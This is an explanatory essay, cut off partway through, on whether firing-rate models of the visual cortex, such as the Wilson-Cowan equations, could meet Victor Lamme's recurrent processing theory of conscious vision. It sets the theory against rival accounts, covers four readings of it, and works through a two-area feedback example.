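# Whether firing-rate models of the cortex could satisfy recurrent processing theory

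## Recurrent processing theory and firing-rate models of cortex

Recurrent processing theory is a neuroscientific theory of conscious vision, developed mainly by Victor Lamme of the University of Amsterdam. It holds that a person consciously sees a stimulus when visual areas of the brain exchange signals about it through feedback and horizontal connections, and that the stimulus stays unseen when activity only sweeps forward from lower visual areas to higher ones. Lamme and Roelfsema drew this distinction in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing* (2000), where they judged that the forward sweep probably cannot produce visual awareness by itself.

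Firing-rate models are mathematical models of brain tissue that track how active neurons are from moment to moment but leave out the individual electrical pulses by which neurons communicate. The best known descend from equations that Wilson and Cowan published in 1972. Such models can include feedback and horizontal connections, so activity can loop through them much as it does through the cortex, but they omit most of the biology behind this looping in the cortex. Whether such a model could satisfy recurrent processing theory depends on how much of that biology the theory requires.

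### Spikes, synapses and rates

*Neuronal Dynamics*, a textbook by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues on modelling neurons, divides the typical neuron into dendrites, a cell body and an axon. The dendrites are branches that collect signals from other neurons. If the total reaching the cell body exceeds a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a voltage pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts one or two milliseconds and travels down the axon, the output fibre, to other cells. All the spikes of a given neuron look alike, so only their number and timing can carry information.

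An axon and a dendrite meet at a synapse. A spike arriving there triggers the release of a chemical transmitter, which crosses a tiny gap to receptors on the receiving neuron. The receptors open channels, ions flow in, and the receiving neuron's voltage shifts by about one millivolt, towards the threshold at an excitatory synapse and away from it at an inhibitory one. The threshold is 20 to 30 millivolts above the resting level, so by the textbook's estimate some 20 to 50 spikes have to arrive within a short window before the receiving neuron fires. One cortical neuron often connects to more than 10,000 others.

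A firing rate is an average number of spikes per second. *Philosophy of the Spike* (Brette, 2015) describes three ways to calculate it. The first averages over time, so 12 spikes from one neuron in 400 milliseconds give a rate of 30 per second. The second averages over neurons, so 150 spikes from 1,000 similar cells within 5 milliseconds also give 30 per second per cell. The third averages over trials. If an experimenter shows the same picture 200 times and counts a total of 30 spikes from one neuron in the same 5 milliseconds of each trial, the rate is again 30 per second. Averaging over time obscures when the neuron fired, averaging over neurons obscures which ones fired, and averaging over trials obscures what happened on any one trial. Brette argues that a rate is an abstraction built on spikes, not a second physical signal that neurons send alongside them.

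### Three kinds of visual connection

Neuroscientists divide the visual cortex into areas that form a rough hierarchy. The primary visual cortex, V1, is at the bottom. Each V1 neuron responds to a small patch of the visual field, and often responds best to a bar or edge at a particular angle. Neurons in higher areas respond to complex shapes or faces. Feedforward connections run up this hierarchy and feedback connections run down it. Horizontal connections, also called lateral connections, join neurons within a single area.

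In a network with only feedforward connections, a signal passes through a fixed number of steps. With lateral or feedback connections, an area's output can become part of its own later input. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, regard the evidence that the primate visual cortex works recurrently as unequivocal. Anatomists find that most connections between areas run in both directions, recordings of neural responses show the timing expected of returning signals, and experimenters can disturb perception by interfering with an area when those signals arrive. Scientists disagree about what the loops are for, and one of several proposals is that they make vision conscious.

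### From the sweep to recurrent processing

According to Lamme's *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), when a photograph of a face appears on a screen, each level of the visual hierarchy needs only about 10 milliseconds to process it, and within 100 to 150 milliseconds the activity has spread through the whole brain and begun to prepare possible movements. During this spread, called the feedforward sweep, neurons respond selectively to colour, depth, motion, shape, and faces from their very first spikes.

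Yet according to recurrent processing theory, the viewer does not yet see the face. The main support comes from masking, in which an experimenter briefly shows a stimulus and then a second image that makes the first invisible. Masked stimuli still activate neurons from V1 up to the frontal eye fields and the motor cortex, though only briefly, so a face-selective neuron can fire when the viewer sees no face.

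Recurrent processing begins when higher areas send signals back down and neurons within each area influence their neighbours. V1 neurons that have already responded to their own small patches of the image then change their activity depending on what is elsewhere in the image. Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme (2001), in *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex*, found that V1 activity after 100 milliseconds was selectively weaker when monkeys failed to detect a stimulus, and other evidence indicates that this late activity results from feedback from higher areas. In a later statement of the theory, *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (2020), Lamme says that the feedforward sweep extracts features and categories, while recurrent processing groups features into objects and separates figures from their backgrounds, so that colour, outline and the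 category "face" are assigned to the same object.

### The dispute over frontal areas

Many researchers accept that recurrent processing is necessary for conscious vision. The theory's distinctive claim is that recurrent processing is also sufficient, even when it stays within visual areas and the person cannot report the stimulus. Two rival families of theory conflict with this claim. According to the global neuronal workspace theory of Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, a content becomes conscious when neurons with long-range connections, many of them frontal, make it available to memory, attention and the control of action. Higher-order theories require the person to represent themselves as being in the visual state, and their proponents usually place that representation in the prefrontal cortex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) describes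 Lamme's four stages of visual processing, which show where the workspace theory differs from his.

| Course of the activity | Recurrent processing theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only, within the visual system | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| Forward only, far enough to influence action | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| Recurrent, within visual areas | Conscious | Preconscious: accessible, not yet conscious |
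| Recurrent and widespread, including frontal areas | Conscious | Conscious |

An experiment by Scholte and colleagues, which Lamme describes in a modified version, belongs in the third row. Participants watched a stream of letters at the centre of a screen and reported white vowels. Occasionally, textured squares appeared around the letters. Half the participants said afterwards that they had not seen any squares, but brain recordings showed recurrent signals between their visual areas in response to the squares. A workspace theorist accepts that these participants did not see the squares. Lamme replies that they may have seen the squares and forgotten them, because their answers afterwards depend on memory and attention as well as experience.

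Lamme concedes that behaviour alone cannot settle this, so the case rests on neural arguments. One is that masked stimuli activate frontal neurons without producing experience, which suggests that frontal activity is not what makes processing conscious. This argument is weaker than it looks, because workspace theory requires sustained, looping activity across the workspace rather than a brief frontal response. The other argument concerns learning. When signals loop, the neurons on both sides of a synapse are active together, which is the condition for Hebbian plasticity, the strengthening of a synapse through such joint activity. Recurrent processing therefore leaves a lasting trace in the brain, unlike a feedforward sweep alone. Lamme also mentions that the NMDA receptor, a slow, voltage-dependent receptor for the transmitter glutamate, helps sustain recurrent processing. He even suggests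 that consciousness could be defined as recurrent processing. Workspace theorists can accept these facts about plasticity and still deny that they show recurrent processing is sufficient for consciousness.

If Lamme is right, a candidate for conscious vision doesn't need frontal lobes, language or the capacity to report anything, so it would be worth asking whether a model of the visual cortex alone could have conscious vision. But the argument from learning appeals to synapses and receptors, which rate models tend to leave out.

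### What a rate model computes

A rate model consists of units, each with a single number for its current activity. To update a unit, the computer multiplies the activity of each unit that connects to it by the strength of the connection, then adds up the results and any outside input. An S-shaped curve converts this total into the activity the unit would reach if its input stayed constant. The computer moves the unit's activity a small part of the way towards that level, then repeats the procedure for the next instant. A feedback connection from a higher unit to a lower one is just another term in the lower unit's sum.

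A standard firing-rate model leaves out the timing of spikes. It represents two neurons that each fire 30 times a second in the same way whether their spikes coincide or alternate, so it cannot represent synchrony, the tendency of different neurons to spike together more often than their rates predict. It also leaves out dendrites, because it adds up all inputs at a single point. It reduces receptors to the strength of a connection, a single number that doesn't distinguish an NMDA receptor from a faster kind. Schwalger and Chizhov, who work on improved rate models, add in *Mind the last spike* (2019) that the parameters of the usual models have no clear link to measurable properties of cells, and that these models miss the random fluctuations that occur in any group of neurons of limited size.

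Most rate models omit plasticity by holding their connection strengths fixed, but the equations do not require this. *Before and beyond the Wilson-Cowan equations* (Chow and Karimipanah, 2019) describes how Stephen Grossberg added changing connection strengths to a model of this family to represent long-term memory. A rate model can therefore learn, though its learning rule operates on rates rather than through the receptors and spikes that produce learning in a brain.

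### One variable per neuron, or one per population

Chow and Karimipanah also point out that a unit can stand for different things. In the original Wilson-Cowan equations, the activity variable is the proportion of a local population of neurons that is active at a given moment. Other modellers use nearly the same equations for a different model of the cortex, in which the variable is the firing rate of one cell.

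A neuron-level rate model of a patch of tissue with 1,000 neurons has 1,000 variables and up to a million connection strengths. If a particular cell in a higher area sends feedback to a particular cell in V1, this kind of model can include that connection. A population rate model may describe the whole patch with two variables, one for the excitatory neurons and one for the inhibitory neurons. If it puts activity at 10 per cent, nothing in the model determines which 100 cells are firing. It also replaces the individual horizontal connections inside the patch with numbers for how strongly each population affects itself and the other.

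The difference between neuron-level and population rate models matters for recurrent processing theory because the theory is about signals that neurons exchange. In a neuron-level model, each neuron has a counterpart, whereas in a population model the exchange is between averages, and some of the loops the theory describes are hidden inside a single unit. Chow and Karimipanah compare this averaging to describing the air in a room by its temperature, pressure and mix of gases, which is enough to tell whether the room will be comfortable. They add that in a system as tightly coupled as the brain, it is unclear which information can safely be discarded. A conclusion about whether one type of rate model satisfies the theory may therefore not apply to the other.

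### Predicting a brain and emulating one

Most rate models exist to explain or predict data, and a model can do that well even if its internal workings are quite unlike a brain's. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) use Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches the outputs of its target, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one.

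For recurrent processing, the difference between matching the cortex's outputs and emulating how it produces them is unusually sharp. As van Bergen and Kriegeskorte explain, an engineer can unroll any recurrent network that runs for a finite number of steps into a feedforward network by making a separate copy of each layer for every step. The new network gives the same outputs but has no loops. Even a perfect match to the outputs of the visual cortex would therefore not show that a model has the recurrence the theory requires, so the serious candidates are firing-rate models meant as emulations.

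Whether a rate model counts as an emulation depends on the level of detail chosen. Zanichelli and colleagues' scale of neuronal accuracy places firing-rate units one step below simple spiking neurons, which rank below neurons with separate compartments. They leave open which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and their report does not discuss consciousness. Brette raises the concern that firing rates might be a by-product of the real process. Blood oxygen in the visual cortex also varies with the angle of a bar on a screen, but nobody concludes that the cortex computes with oxygen. If firing rates are a by-product too, a model could reproduce every rate and still miss the causes.

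### The question

A rate model of the visual cortex could run on a computer without simulating any spikes. When the model received an image, activity would pass up from level to level, return through feedback and spread through horizontal connections. The strength and timing of this recurrent activity would match averaged recordings from a living brain. If the feedback dynamics are the same, does the absence of spikes matter by recurrent processing theory's own standards?

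If the precise timing of spikes affects how feedback unfolds in the cortex, a model without spikes could not have the same dynamics. Researchers can use experiments and mathematics to find out whether spike timing has this effect. Even if the dynamics do carry over, whether the model satisfies the theory depends on what recurrent processing means. It could mean repeating certain operations on their own earlier results, on any hardware, or it could require physical units that receive signals shaped by their own earlier output. It could also mean a process in living tissue, with receptors that support plasticity. Or the theory may only separate seen from unseen stimuli in brains that already meet other conditions for consciousness, which nobody has specified.

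## What the theory's authors say is required

Over twenty-five years, Victor Lamme has given different accounts of why recurrent processing matters, pointing sometimes to a type of connection, sometimes to a function of the visual system, and sometimes to the chemistry of synapses. A firing-rate model can have the connections and may be able to perform the function, but it leaves out the chemistry. Whether it could satisfy the theory therefore depends on which of these Lamme regards as essential.

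### Connections and grouping

Lamme and Roelfsema (2000) distinguished unconscious from conscious vision by the type of connection involved. As Lamme recalls in *The Crack of Dawn* (2015), they held that feedforward connections make neurons selective for features and categories, and that this happens without consciousness.

Single neurons combine some features. A V1 neuron that prefers bars at a certain angle often prefers a certain direction of motion too, so its response combines the two features even in an anaesthetised animal. Other combinations require many neurons. Suppose that a square on a screen consists of short lines slanting left, and its background of short lines slanting right. A V1 neuron typically covers about one degree of the visual field, so at first it responds to left-slanting lines in the same way whether they belong to a small square or to a background that fills the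 screen. To pick out the square, the cortex has to combine the responses of many such neurons through horizontal and feedback connections, in a series of steps that Lamme calls incremental grouping.

This division isn't defined in terms of particular receptors or the timing of individual spikes. A rate model with feedback and horizontal terms has the right kinds of connection, and a modeller can run it to find out whether it groups the lines correctly.

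### Three passages from 2006

Six years later Lamme went further: "We could even define consciousness as recurrent processing." He wanted a criterion for people whose reports are a poor guide to their experience, such as patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. Recordings of sufficiently strong recurrent interactions in such a patient would count as evidence of experience, even if the patient denied seeing anything. Lamme compares this to calling a dolphin a mammal or sodium a metal despite appearances.

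This definition is based on connectivity and activity, and near the end of the paper he says that he does not claim it is ultimately correct. He advocates giving neural evidence as much weight as behaviour, and he allows that other researchers might propose different neural definitions. So the sentence is weaker evidence than it looks for the view that anything with recurrent processing is conscious.

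Lamme supports the definition with his argument about learning. He says that looping signals keep the neurons on both sides of a synapse active together, which satisfies the Hebb rule, so recurrent processing changes the brain and a feedforward sweep alone does not. He adds that spreading the activity to frontal areas would not make a comparable difference, because neurons there fire the same kind of spikes as neurons at the back of the head. He concludes that recurrence is the key ingredient and that "we need consciousness to learn".

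The weak step in the argument is the contrast with the feedforward sweep. A feedforward synapse that helps make its target fire also has active neurons on both sides, if only briefly. The argument holds only if recurrence produces a longer or closer overlap, and Lamme does not say how long or how close. If the overlap can be loose, a rate model can represent it, since it has an activity level for each side of a connection and can strengthen the connection when both are high. If the spikes have to fall within a few milliseconds of each other, an ordinary rate model cannot represent that timing. By 2015 Lamme was calling the link between consciousness and learning controversial, because many experimenters had reported perceptual learning without awareness. He thinks some of their participants may have seen the stimuli without attending to them.

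In a box of outstanding questions, Lamme asks why recurrent processing would give rise to experience at all, and admits that this is difficult to answer. He suggests studying the molecular mechanisms that sustain recurrent processing, such as the activation of NMDA receptors, and combining the findings with theories about why recurrence matters. Elsewhere in the paper he notes that plasticity involves specific synapses and receptor types, and that this might lead to an understanding of consciousness at the cellular or molecular level. He presents NMDA receptors as a lead for research and doesn't say that a system without them would be unconscious.

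In the same box, Lamme asks whether prolonged firing could sustain experience without any recurrence, a question that gets less attention and bears more directly on rate models. Recurrent interactions always come with prolonged firing in high-level neurons, and the longer face-selective cells fire, the more visible a masked face tends to be. To separate the two, he suggests using magnetic pulses to interrupt the feedback to V1 while recording from face-selective cells. So although he proposes in this paper to define consciousness as recurrent processing, he leaves open whether the loops matter or only the sustained activity they cause, which a rate variable represents.

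### Neural mechanism and physical scale

In *How neuroscience will change our view on consciousness* (2010), Lamme leaned towards a cellular mechanism for consciousness. He argued that there could be a "fundamental neural difference" between feedforward and recurrent processing, and that we should expect consciousness to go with a "basic neural mechanism" (both quoted in Butlin, Long and colleagues, *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). A rate model might have this mechanism if it is a pattern of signalling, but not if it is a type of receptor.

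*The Crack of Dawn* combines all three kinds of account. Lamme proposes that conscious representations depend on recurrent interactions that extend processing over space and time, and that the brain needs consciousness when no single specialised mechanism can represent a stimulus, such as a camouflaged animal that differs only subtly from the forest in texture or motion. He also proposes that conscious processing triggers plasticity, so that with practice the brain builds dedicated connections that do the same job quickly and unconsciously. He supports the link to plasticity with experiments in which drugs that block NMDA receptors impaired figure-ground processing.

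He uses "extent in space" to mean physical distance. For a V1 neuron's response to reflect whether its patch of the image lies on the figure or the background, information has to travel about 20 millimetres across the cortex. This takes about 6 milliseconds along feedback fibres, which conduct signals at about 3.5 metres per second, and nearly 60 milliseconds along horizontal fibres, which are roughly ten times slower. A modeller can include these delays in a rate model, but adding a number for a delay does not add physical distance.

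Lamme suggests in a footnote that an exchange of information might need a particular extent in time and space to produce a conscious sensation. The same exchange might produce none if it ran much more slowly, as in a plant, or much faster, as in a supercomputer, or if it took place over a smaller space, as in a microchip, or a larger one, as on the internet. Of Lamme's remarks, this one bears most directly on emulation. It would count against a rate model running on a chip, and equally against a chip that simulated every spike and synapse.

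Lamme introduces the idea that distance matters with "it could even be", and there is little evidence for it. In recordings from patients with disorders of consciousness, the amount of information shared between electrode sites at least 10 centimetres apart distinguished minimally conscious patients from those in a vegetative state. But signals that travel further in a brain also tend to take longer and pass through more stages of processing. Recordings from brains alone therefore cannot show whether distance or the number of stages matters, and Lamme mentions the number of processing steps alongside distance and time.

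In *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018), Lamme worries that theories like his include too much. He observes that many theories seem to imply a high degree of panpsychism, the view that all beings or even lifeless objects have conscious experience. He asks whether the theories need "missing ingredients" that would set a lower bound on which "beings or devices" are conscious. In a passage quoted in the online essay *Physical theories of consciousness reduce to panpsychism*, he points out that two neurons connected in both directions are enough for the distinction between feedforward and recurrent processing. Two units of a rate model can be connected in the same way. If recurrence needs a further ingredient, the right connections would not be enough for a rate model to satisfy the theory. Whether it could do so would depend on whether the ingredient is a function it can perform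 or a material it lacks.

### The turn to perceptual organisation

In his 2020 paper, Lamme bases his case on visual functions, which he sorts by whether they continue when a stimulus is invisible. A function that runs without any conscious sensation, such as detecting an orientation or categorising a face, cannot be sufficient for conscious vision. It may still contribute, just as an eye contributes to vision but cannot see on its own. The candidates are functions that occur only when the person consciously sees the stimulus. The strongest candidate is perceptual organisation, which means grouping features into objects and separating figures from backgrounds. It fails under masking but continues when attention is elsewhere.

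A second reason for requiring recurrence is that it helps explain why conscious vision presents a unified scene. *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (2020) treats perceptual organisation as the process that produces this unity, and recurrent connections as the means by which the cortex carries it out. In 2006 Lamme had started from recurrence and pointed to learning to show why it mattered. The 2020 argument does not rely on the Hebb rule or plasticity, and drugs appear only in a list of things that affect figure-ground signals. Lamme acknowledges that his evidence is correlational, and that it is hard in practice to show that a function is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness.

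This version is much easier for rate models to satisfy, because it depends on what a system can do rather than what it consists of. The most recent text, *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), goes further in the same direction. It follows a public debate in 2022 and presents five theories in their proponents' own words, with Lamme as one of the contributors. A table of each theory's commitments lists the metaphysical commitment of recurrent processing theory as functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of. A note adds that the functions in question "happen to be mediated by recurrent interactions in most brains". NMDA receptors and perceptual learning are both qualified with the word "possibly".

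The phrase "happen to be" seems to make recurrence just one way of organising a visual scene. A rate model that organised a scene as the cortex does would then qualify, even without spikes. Oddly for a theory named after recurrence, a feedforward network that did the same might also qualify.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on one cell of a table. First, in the accompanying text Lamme still distinguishes conscious from unconscious processing by whether it is recurrent or feedforward, and still says that local recurrence might be sufficient for experience. Second, a purely functional definition is hard to reconcile with his 2015 claim that practice makes conscious processing unconscious. If the brain can solve the same visual problem consciously through loops and later unconsciously through dedicated connections, then the way the system reaches the result must matter as well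 as the result itself. Lamme also admits in that paper that separating a face from a blank background is a kind of figure-ground segregation that clearly doesn't depend on consciousness.

Functionalism also doesn't settle whether machines could be conscious. In Mudrik and colleagues' table, the entry for predictive processing, a theory that treats perception as prediction, distinguishes computational from non-computational functionalism. Lamme doesn't specify in his entry which kind he means. Stanislas Dehaene states in the same paper that engineers could in principle build the architecture of his workspace theory into machines, but Lamme makes no such statement in his section. The table allows that other animals, possibly even insects, share the basic mechanisms of conscious experience, but neither the table nor Lamme's section identifies anything that machines lack.

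### Why a neural definition leaves the level open

Lamme's 2006 proposal defines consciousness in neural terms, but this doesn't settle whether a model without real neurons could satisfy the theory. He contrasts "neural" with "behavioural" and "introspective" because he is arguing about whether a verbal report or a brain recording should count as evidence that a person saw something. The disputes he says neural measures could settle concern brain disease, locked-in syndrome, coma, anaesthesia and animals, all cases where there is a living brain to measure.

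His method has the same limit. He compares seen with unseen stimuli, or waking with anaesthesia, and looks for what differs. Spikes occur on both sides of these comparisons, as do neurons, synapses and blood supply. The comparisons can show that spikes are not sufficient for experience, since the feedforward sweep is full of them, but not whether spikes are necessary, because they are never removed. Butlin and colleagues discuss a general form of this problem, which they credit to the philosopher Jonathan Birch: evidence that a process is sufficient for consciousness in humans doesn't show how far its details can be relaxed in another system before it stops being sufficient.

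The phrase "recurrent processing" is also vague about detail. It could refer to a wiring diagram, to activity that returns to where it began, or to what receptors do when that activity arrives. In the experiment where participants missed the textured squares, researchers detected recurrent processing with scalp electrodes, magnetic sensors and brain scans, each of which combines signals from very large numbers of neurons. If such averages are enough to establish that recurrent processing has occurred, the term does not obviously refer to anything finer. But researchers can detect a process through its average effects even when the process involves more than those effects. Lamme mentions in another footnote that neurons in monkeys showed somewhat less synchrony before trials on which the animals failed to see a figure, but he does not make synchrony a condition of consciousness.

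### Four readings

Butlin and colleagues set out to assess whether AI systems could be conscious, so they had to decide what recurrent processing theory implies for something other than a brain. They distinguish four readings of the theory.

On the algorithmic reading, a system need only apply the same operations repeatedly to its own earlier results. A feedforward network made by unrolling a recurrent one still does this, because its layers share the same connection strengths. On the implementational reading, individual physical units must process information repeatedly, as neurons do when feedback brings them signals shaped by their own earlier output. On the biological reading, recurrent processing matters because it recruits particular transmitters and receptors that support plasticity. On the vision-only reading, the theory distinguishes seen from unseen stimuli in creatures that already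 meet the background conditions for consciousness, which it does not state.

Other researchers had read recurrent processing theory as implementational and criticised it on that basis, but Lamme suggested to Butlin and colleagues, in personal communication, that it could also be read as a weaker algorithmic claim. Almost any looping program would meet that condition. He also suggested a biological reading, which no program could satisfy because it requires real receptors. Perhaps Lamme was distinguishing what the theory could mean from what he suspects is true, but Butlin and colleagues report each reply in one sentence without quoting him. The replies are good evidence that he had not committed himself to one reading by 2023, but they don't reliably show which one he favoured.

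The table shows how the readings apply to a rate model of the visual cortex with feedback and horizontal connections, first on an ordinary computer and then on a circuit that has a separate physical component for each unit.

| Reading | Ordinary computer | Special circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Meets the condition | Meets the condition |
| Implementational | Does not meet it | Meets it, if the units count as neurons |
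| Biological | Does not meet it | Does not meet it |
| Vision-only | Undetermined | Undetermined |

The absence of spikes does not by itself determine the outcome in any row. A spiking model with the same connections would get the same entries, except that its units would more plausibly count as neurons.

The algorithmic condition is easy to meet. Even a population rate model with a single group of neurons that excites itself repeatedly applies the same operation to its earlier result. Butlin and colleagues call the condition weak and note that many AI systems meet it, but they still adopt it as one of their two indicators from recurrent processing theory. The other is perceptual organisation, in line with Lamme's 2020 paper.

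On the implementational reading, the equations matter less than the machine that runs them. Butlin and colleagues say that this reading would require each unit to have its own piece of hardware, which a standard simulation does not provide. It also matters whether each variable represents a neuron or a population. In a neuron-level model on the special circuit, each component stands in for a cell and receives signals shaped by its own earlier output. In a population model, each component stands in for perhaps a thousand cells, and the loops among those cells have no physical counterpart.

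If the biological reading requires actual receptors, it rules out every artificial system, however detailed. Butlin and colleagues set it aside for that reason, which reflects the purpose of their report rather than evidence against the reading. A weaker version requires only that something do what the receptor does. A modeller could imitate the NMDA receptor's slowness and voltage dependence with slow feedback currents that grow with the receiving unit's activity, and add a Hebbian learning rule. On the weaker version, such a model would be a candidate, but a rate model with fixed connections and no such currents would not. Lamme does not say in his remarks about receptors which version he means.

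Butlin and colleagues consider the vision-only reading reasonable, because nobody has extended the theory beyond vision and because it is doubtful that visual areas kept alive in a dish would be conscious. Lamme is less sure about the second reason. In a footnote to the finding about sites 10 centimetres apart, he wonders whether any piece of cortex that large might be conscious if it were on life support. If isolated visual cortex would not be conscious, even with all its spikes, receptors and loops, then it lacks something consciousness requires, and a more detailed model of visual cortex would lack it too.

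## What firing-rate equations keep and lose

Lamme's texts leave open how much neural detail recurrent processing needs. The narrower question of whether feedback between visual areas still unfolds in the same way when a modeller replaces spikes with smooth rates can be partly answered with mathematics. It does under some conditions, which theorists know fairly well because they have derived rate equations from spiking neurons and compared the two.

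### From spiking cells to two equations

Wilson and Cowan (1972), in *Excitatory and Inhibitory Interactions in Localized Populations of Model Neurons*, described a small patch of cortex containing excitatory and inhibitory cells. They ignored the cells' positions and assumed random connections, dense enough that some path joins almost any two cells. They also relied on experiments in which neighbouring cortical cells responded almost identically to the same stimulus. If the cells in a patch are nearly interchangeable, it may matter how many of them fire but not which ones. Wilson and Cowan also assumed that how often a cell spikes matters, rather than any individual spike.

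Their equations for the patch are:

τₑ dE/dt = −E + (kₑ − rₑE) · Sₑ(c₁E − c₂I + P)

τᵢ dI/dt = −I + (kᵢ − rᵢI) · Sᵢ(c₃E − c₄I + Q)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E, I | Proportion of the excitatory and of the inhibitory cells that fire per unit of time |
| dE/dt, dI/dt | How fast E and I are changing |
| τₑ, τᵢ | Time constants: how slowly each population responds to a change in input |
| c₁, c₂ | Strength of the excitatory and inhibitory connections onto excitatory cells |
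| c₃, c₄ | Strength of the excitatory and inhibitory connections onto inhibitory cells |
| P, Q | Input from outside the patch to the excitatory and to the inhibitory cells |
| Sₑ, Sᵢ | S-shaped curves: the proportion of cells that a given total input brings to threshold |
| rₑ, rᵢ | Length of the refractory period, the pause after a spike during which a cell cannot fire again |
| kₑ, kᵢ | Maximum values of Sₑ and Sᵢ, a little below 1 because zero stands for normal background activity |

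If 1 per cent of the excitatory cells fire in each millisecond, each cell fires 10 spikes per second on average. The term c₁E is a loop because it feeds the excitatory population's output back to that population as input.

To derive the equations, Wilson and Cowan first worked out how many cells are free to fire. With 1 per cent of cells firing per millisecond and a refractory period of 2 milliseconds, 2 per cent are unavailable at any moment. Then they worked out how many cells receive enough input. Thresholds differ between cells, and a total input x is enough for every cell whose threshold is below x, so

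S(x) = ∫₀ˣ D(θ) dθ

where D(θ) is the distribution of thresholds θ across the population. If most thresholds lie near one value, S rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The smooth curve comes from the differences between cells, since each cell in the derivation either reaches its threshold or doesn't. This step requires every cell to have so many incoming connections that all of them receive roughly the same total.

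The total is recent excitation minus recent inhibition, with older contributions fading over about 4 milliseconds. Wilson and Cowan multiplied the proportion of cells free to fire by the proportion at threshold, which is correct only if the two are independent. They aren't quite, because a cell with strong input now probably had strong input a moment ago, and so may have just fired. Wilson and Cowan included a term for this correlation in their original derivation, but then set it to zero, arguing that random fluctuations in the cells' inputs and thresholds keep the correlation small. The resulting equations don't include those fluctuations.

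Lastly, Wilson and Cowan replaced each activity with its moving average over a short interval, which they called time coarse-graining. They compared computer solutions with and without this averaging for a purely excitatory population. Without it, activity usually oscillated around its final level before settling, with a period of twice the refractory period. With it, activity rose smoothly to the same level. Wilson and Cowan thought the lost oscillation unimportant because its period would rarely exceed 6 milliseconds and depends on the refractory period, so it could not carry information about the stimulus to other cells. They concluded that the averaged equations are correct for studying how a population behaves over about 100 milliseconds. The V1 activity that Supèr and colleagues linked to detection came after 100 milliseconds, which is slow enough for these equations. But this conclusion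 assumes that faster events don't affect slower ones, and Wilson and Cowan did not test that for a network of visual areas.

The 1972 model also left out fluctuations and correlations and dealt only with average numbers of active cells, as Cowan later acknowledged in *Wilson-Cowan Equations for Neocortical Dynamics* (Cowan, Neuman and van Drongelen, 2016). That paper gives a version that repeats the two equations at every position in the cortex and makes the strength of a connection depend on the distance between the positions it links. This version has horizontal connections, but it still doesn't distinguish between two excitatory cells at the same position.

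### Feedback between two areas

A simpler pair of equations shows what feedback does to firing rates. Let r₁ be the average rate in a lower visual area and r₂ the average rate in a higher one:

τ dr₁/dt = −r₁ + I + b·r₂

τ dr₂/dt = −r₂ + a·r₁

Here I is the visual input to the lower area (no longer inhibitory activity), a is the strength of the feedforward connection and b is the strength of the feedback. A straight line replaces the S-shaped curve, which is reasonable when rates change only moderately. Suppose τ is 10 milliseconds, I is 10 spikes per second, a is 0.8 and b is 0.5.

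When the rates have stopped changing, r₂ equals 0.8 × r₁, and r₁ equals 10 + 0.5 × r₂. Substituting the first equation into the second gives r₁ = 10 / (1 − 0.4), or 16.7 spikes per second. Without feedback, b is zero and r₁ settles at 10. Feedback therefore raises the lower area's response by two thirds for the same visual input.

The increase takes time. The table shows r₁ after the input switches on, with both areas starting from zero.

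| Time after input starts | r₁ with feedback (spikes/s) | r₁ without feedback (spikes/s) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 6.6 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| 20 ms | 10.0 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 50 ms | 14.5 | 9.9 | 4.6 |
| 100 ms | 16.3 | 10.0 | 6.3 |

Without feedback, the lower area gets halfway to its final rate in 7 milliseconds. The extra response due to feedback takes about 36 milliseconds to reach half its final size. It is slower because the two areas together have two time constants, τ / (1 + √(ab)), which is about 6 milliseconds, and τ / (1 − √(ab)), which is about 27 milliseconds. The second is long because each area helps to keep the other active while both approach their final rates.

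So two rate equations are enough to produce an early response that hardly depends on feedback and a later one that does, in the same order as the feedforward sweep and recurrent processing. The 27 milliseconds follow from the chosen numbers. Stronger connections would make the build-up slower still, and if a × b reached 1, the rates would grow without limit. This doesn't happen in real neurons because their responses level off. Sanzeni, Histed and Brunel (2020), in *Response nonlinearities in networks of spiking neurons*, found that networks of spiking neurons respond linearly only when their connections are very strong. At moderate strengths, the response is nonlinear near both onset and saturation, and rate models can capture some of these nonlinearities but not others.

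### Why averages need many independent neurons

An equation for an average rate works best when the neurons are numerous and their random variations are unrelated. If 1,000 neurons fire randomly and independently, each 10 times a second on average, they produce about 50 spikes in 5 milliseconds, and the count typically varies by about 7, or 14 per cent. With only 100 neurons, the expected count is 5 and the typical variation is 45 per cent. A standard rate equation gives the same smooth value for both populations, although the smaller one's actual activity is often far from it.

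*Dynamic Mean Field Theories for Nonlinear Noise in Recurrent Neuronal Networks* (2026) divides fluctuations into those private to each neuron and those common to the whole population. As the population grows, the private fluctuations average out but the common ones remain, so even weak correlations limit how much adding neurons helps. If the spike counts of every pair of neurons have a correlation of 0.01, the average count of 1,000 neurons varies about as much as that of 91 independent ones, and adding more neurons can't reduce the variation below that of 100 independent ones.

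Standard rate equations also misdescribe how a population responds to fast changes in input. A neuron's voltage climbs towards its threshold, then drops back after a spike and starts again. In a population that fires asynchronously, the neurons are at different stages of this climb, so about the same number reach threshold at every moment. A sudden strong input pushes many of them over the threshold together. Their voltages then drop together, and they become ready to fire again at about the same time. The population's rate swings up and down until noise has spread the voltages out again, whereas in a standard rate equation it moves smoothly to the new level.

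### How large the errors are

Ostojic and Brunel (2011), in *From Spiking Neuron Models to Linear-Nonlinear Models*, measured the errors for single model neurons. They gave a neuron the same varying input on many trials, with different background noise each time, and averaged its spikes across trials. They then tried to predict this average by smoothing the input over time and using a fixed curve to convert the result to a rate, which is essentially what a unit in a rate model does.

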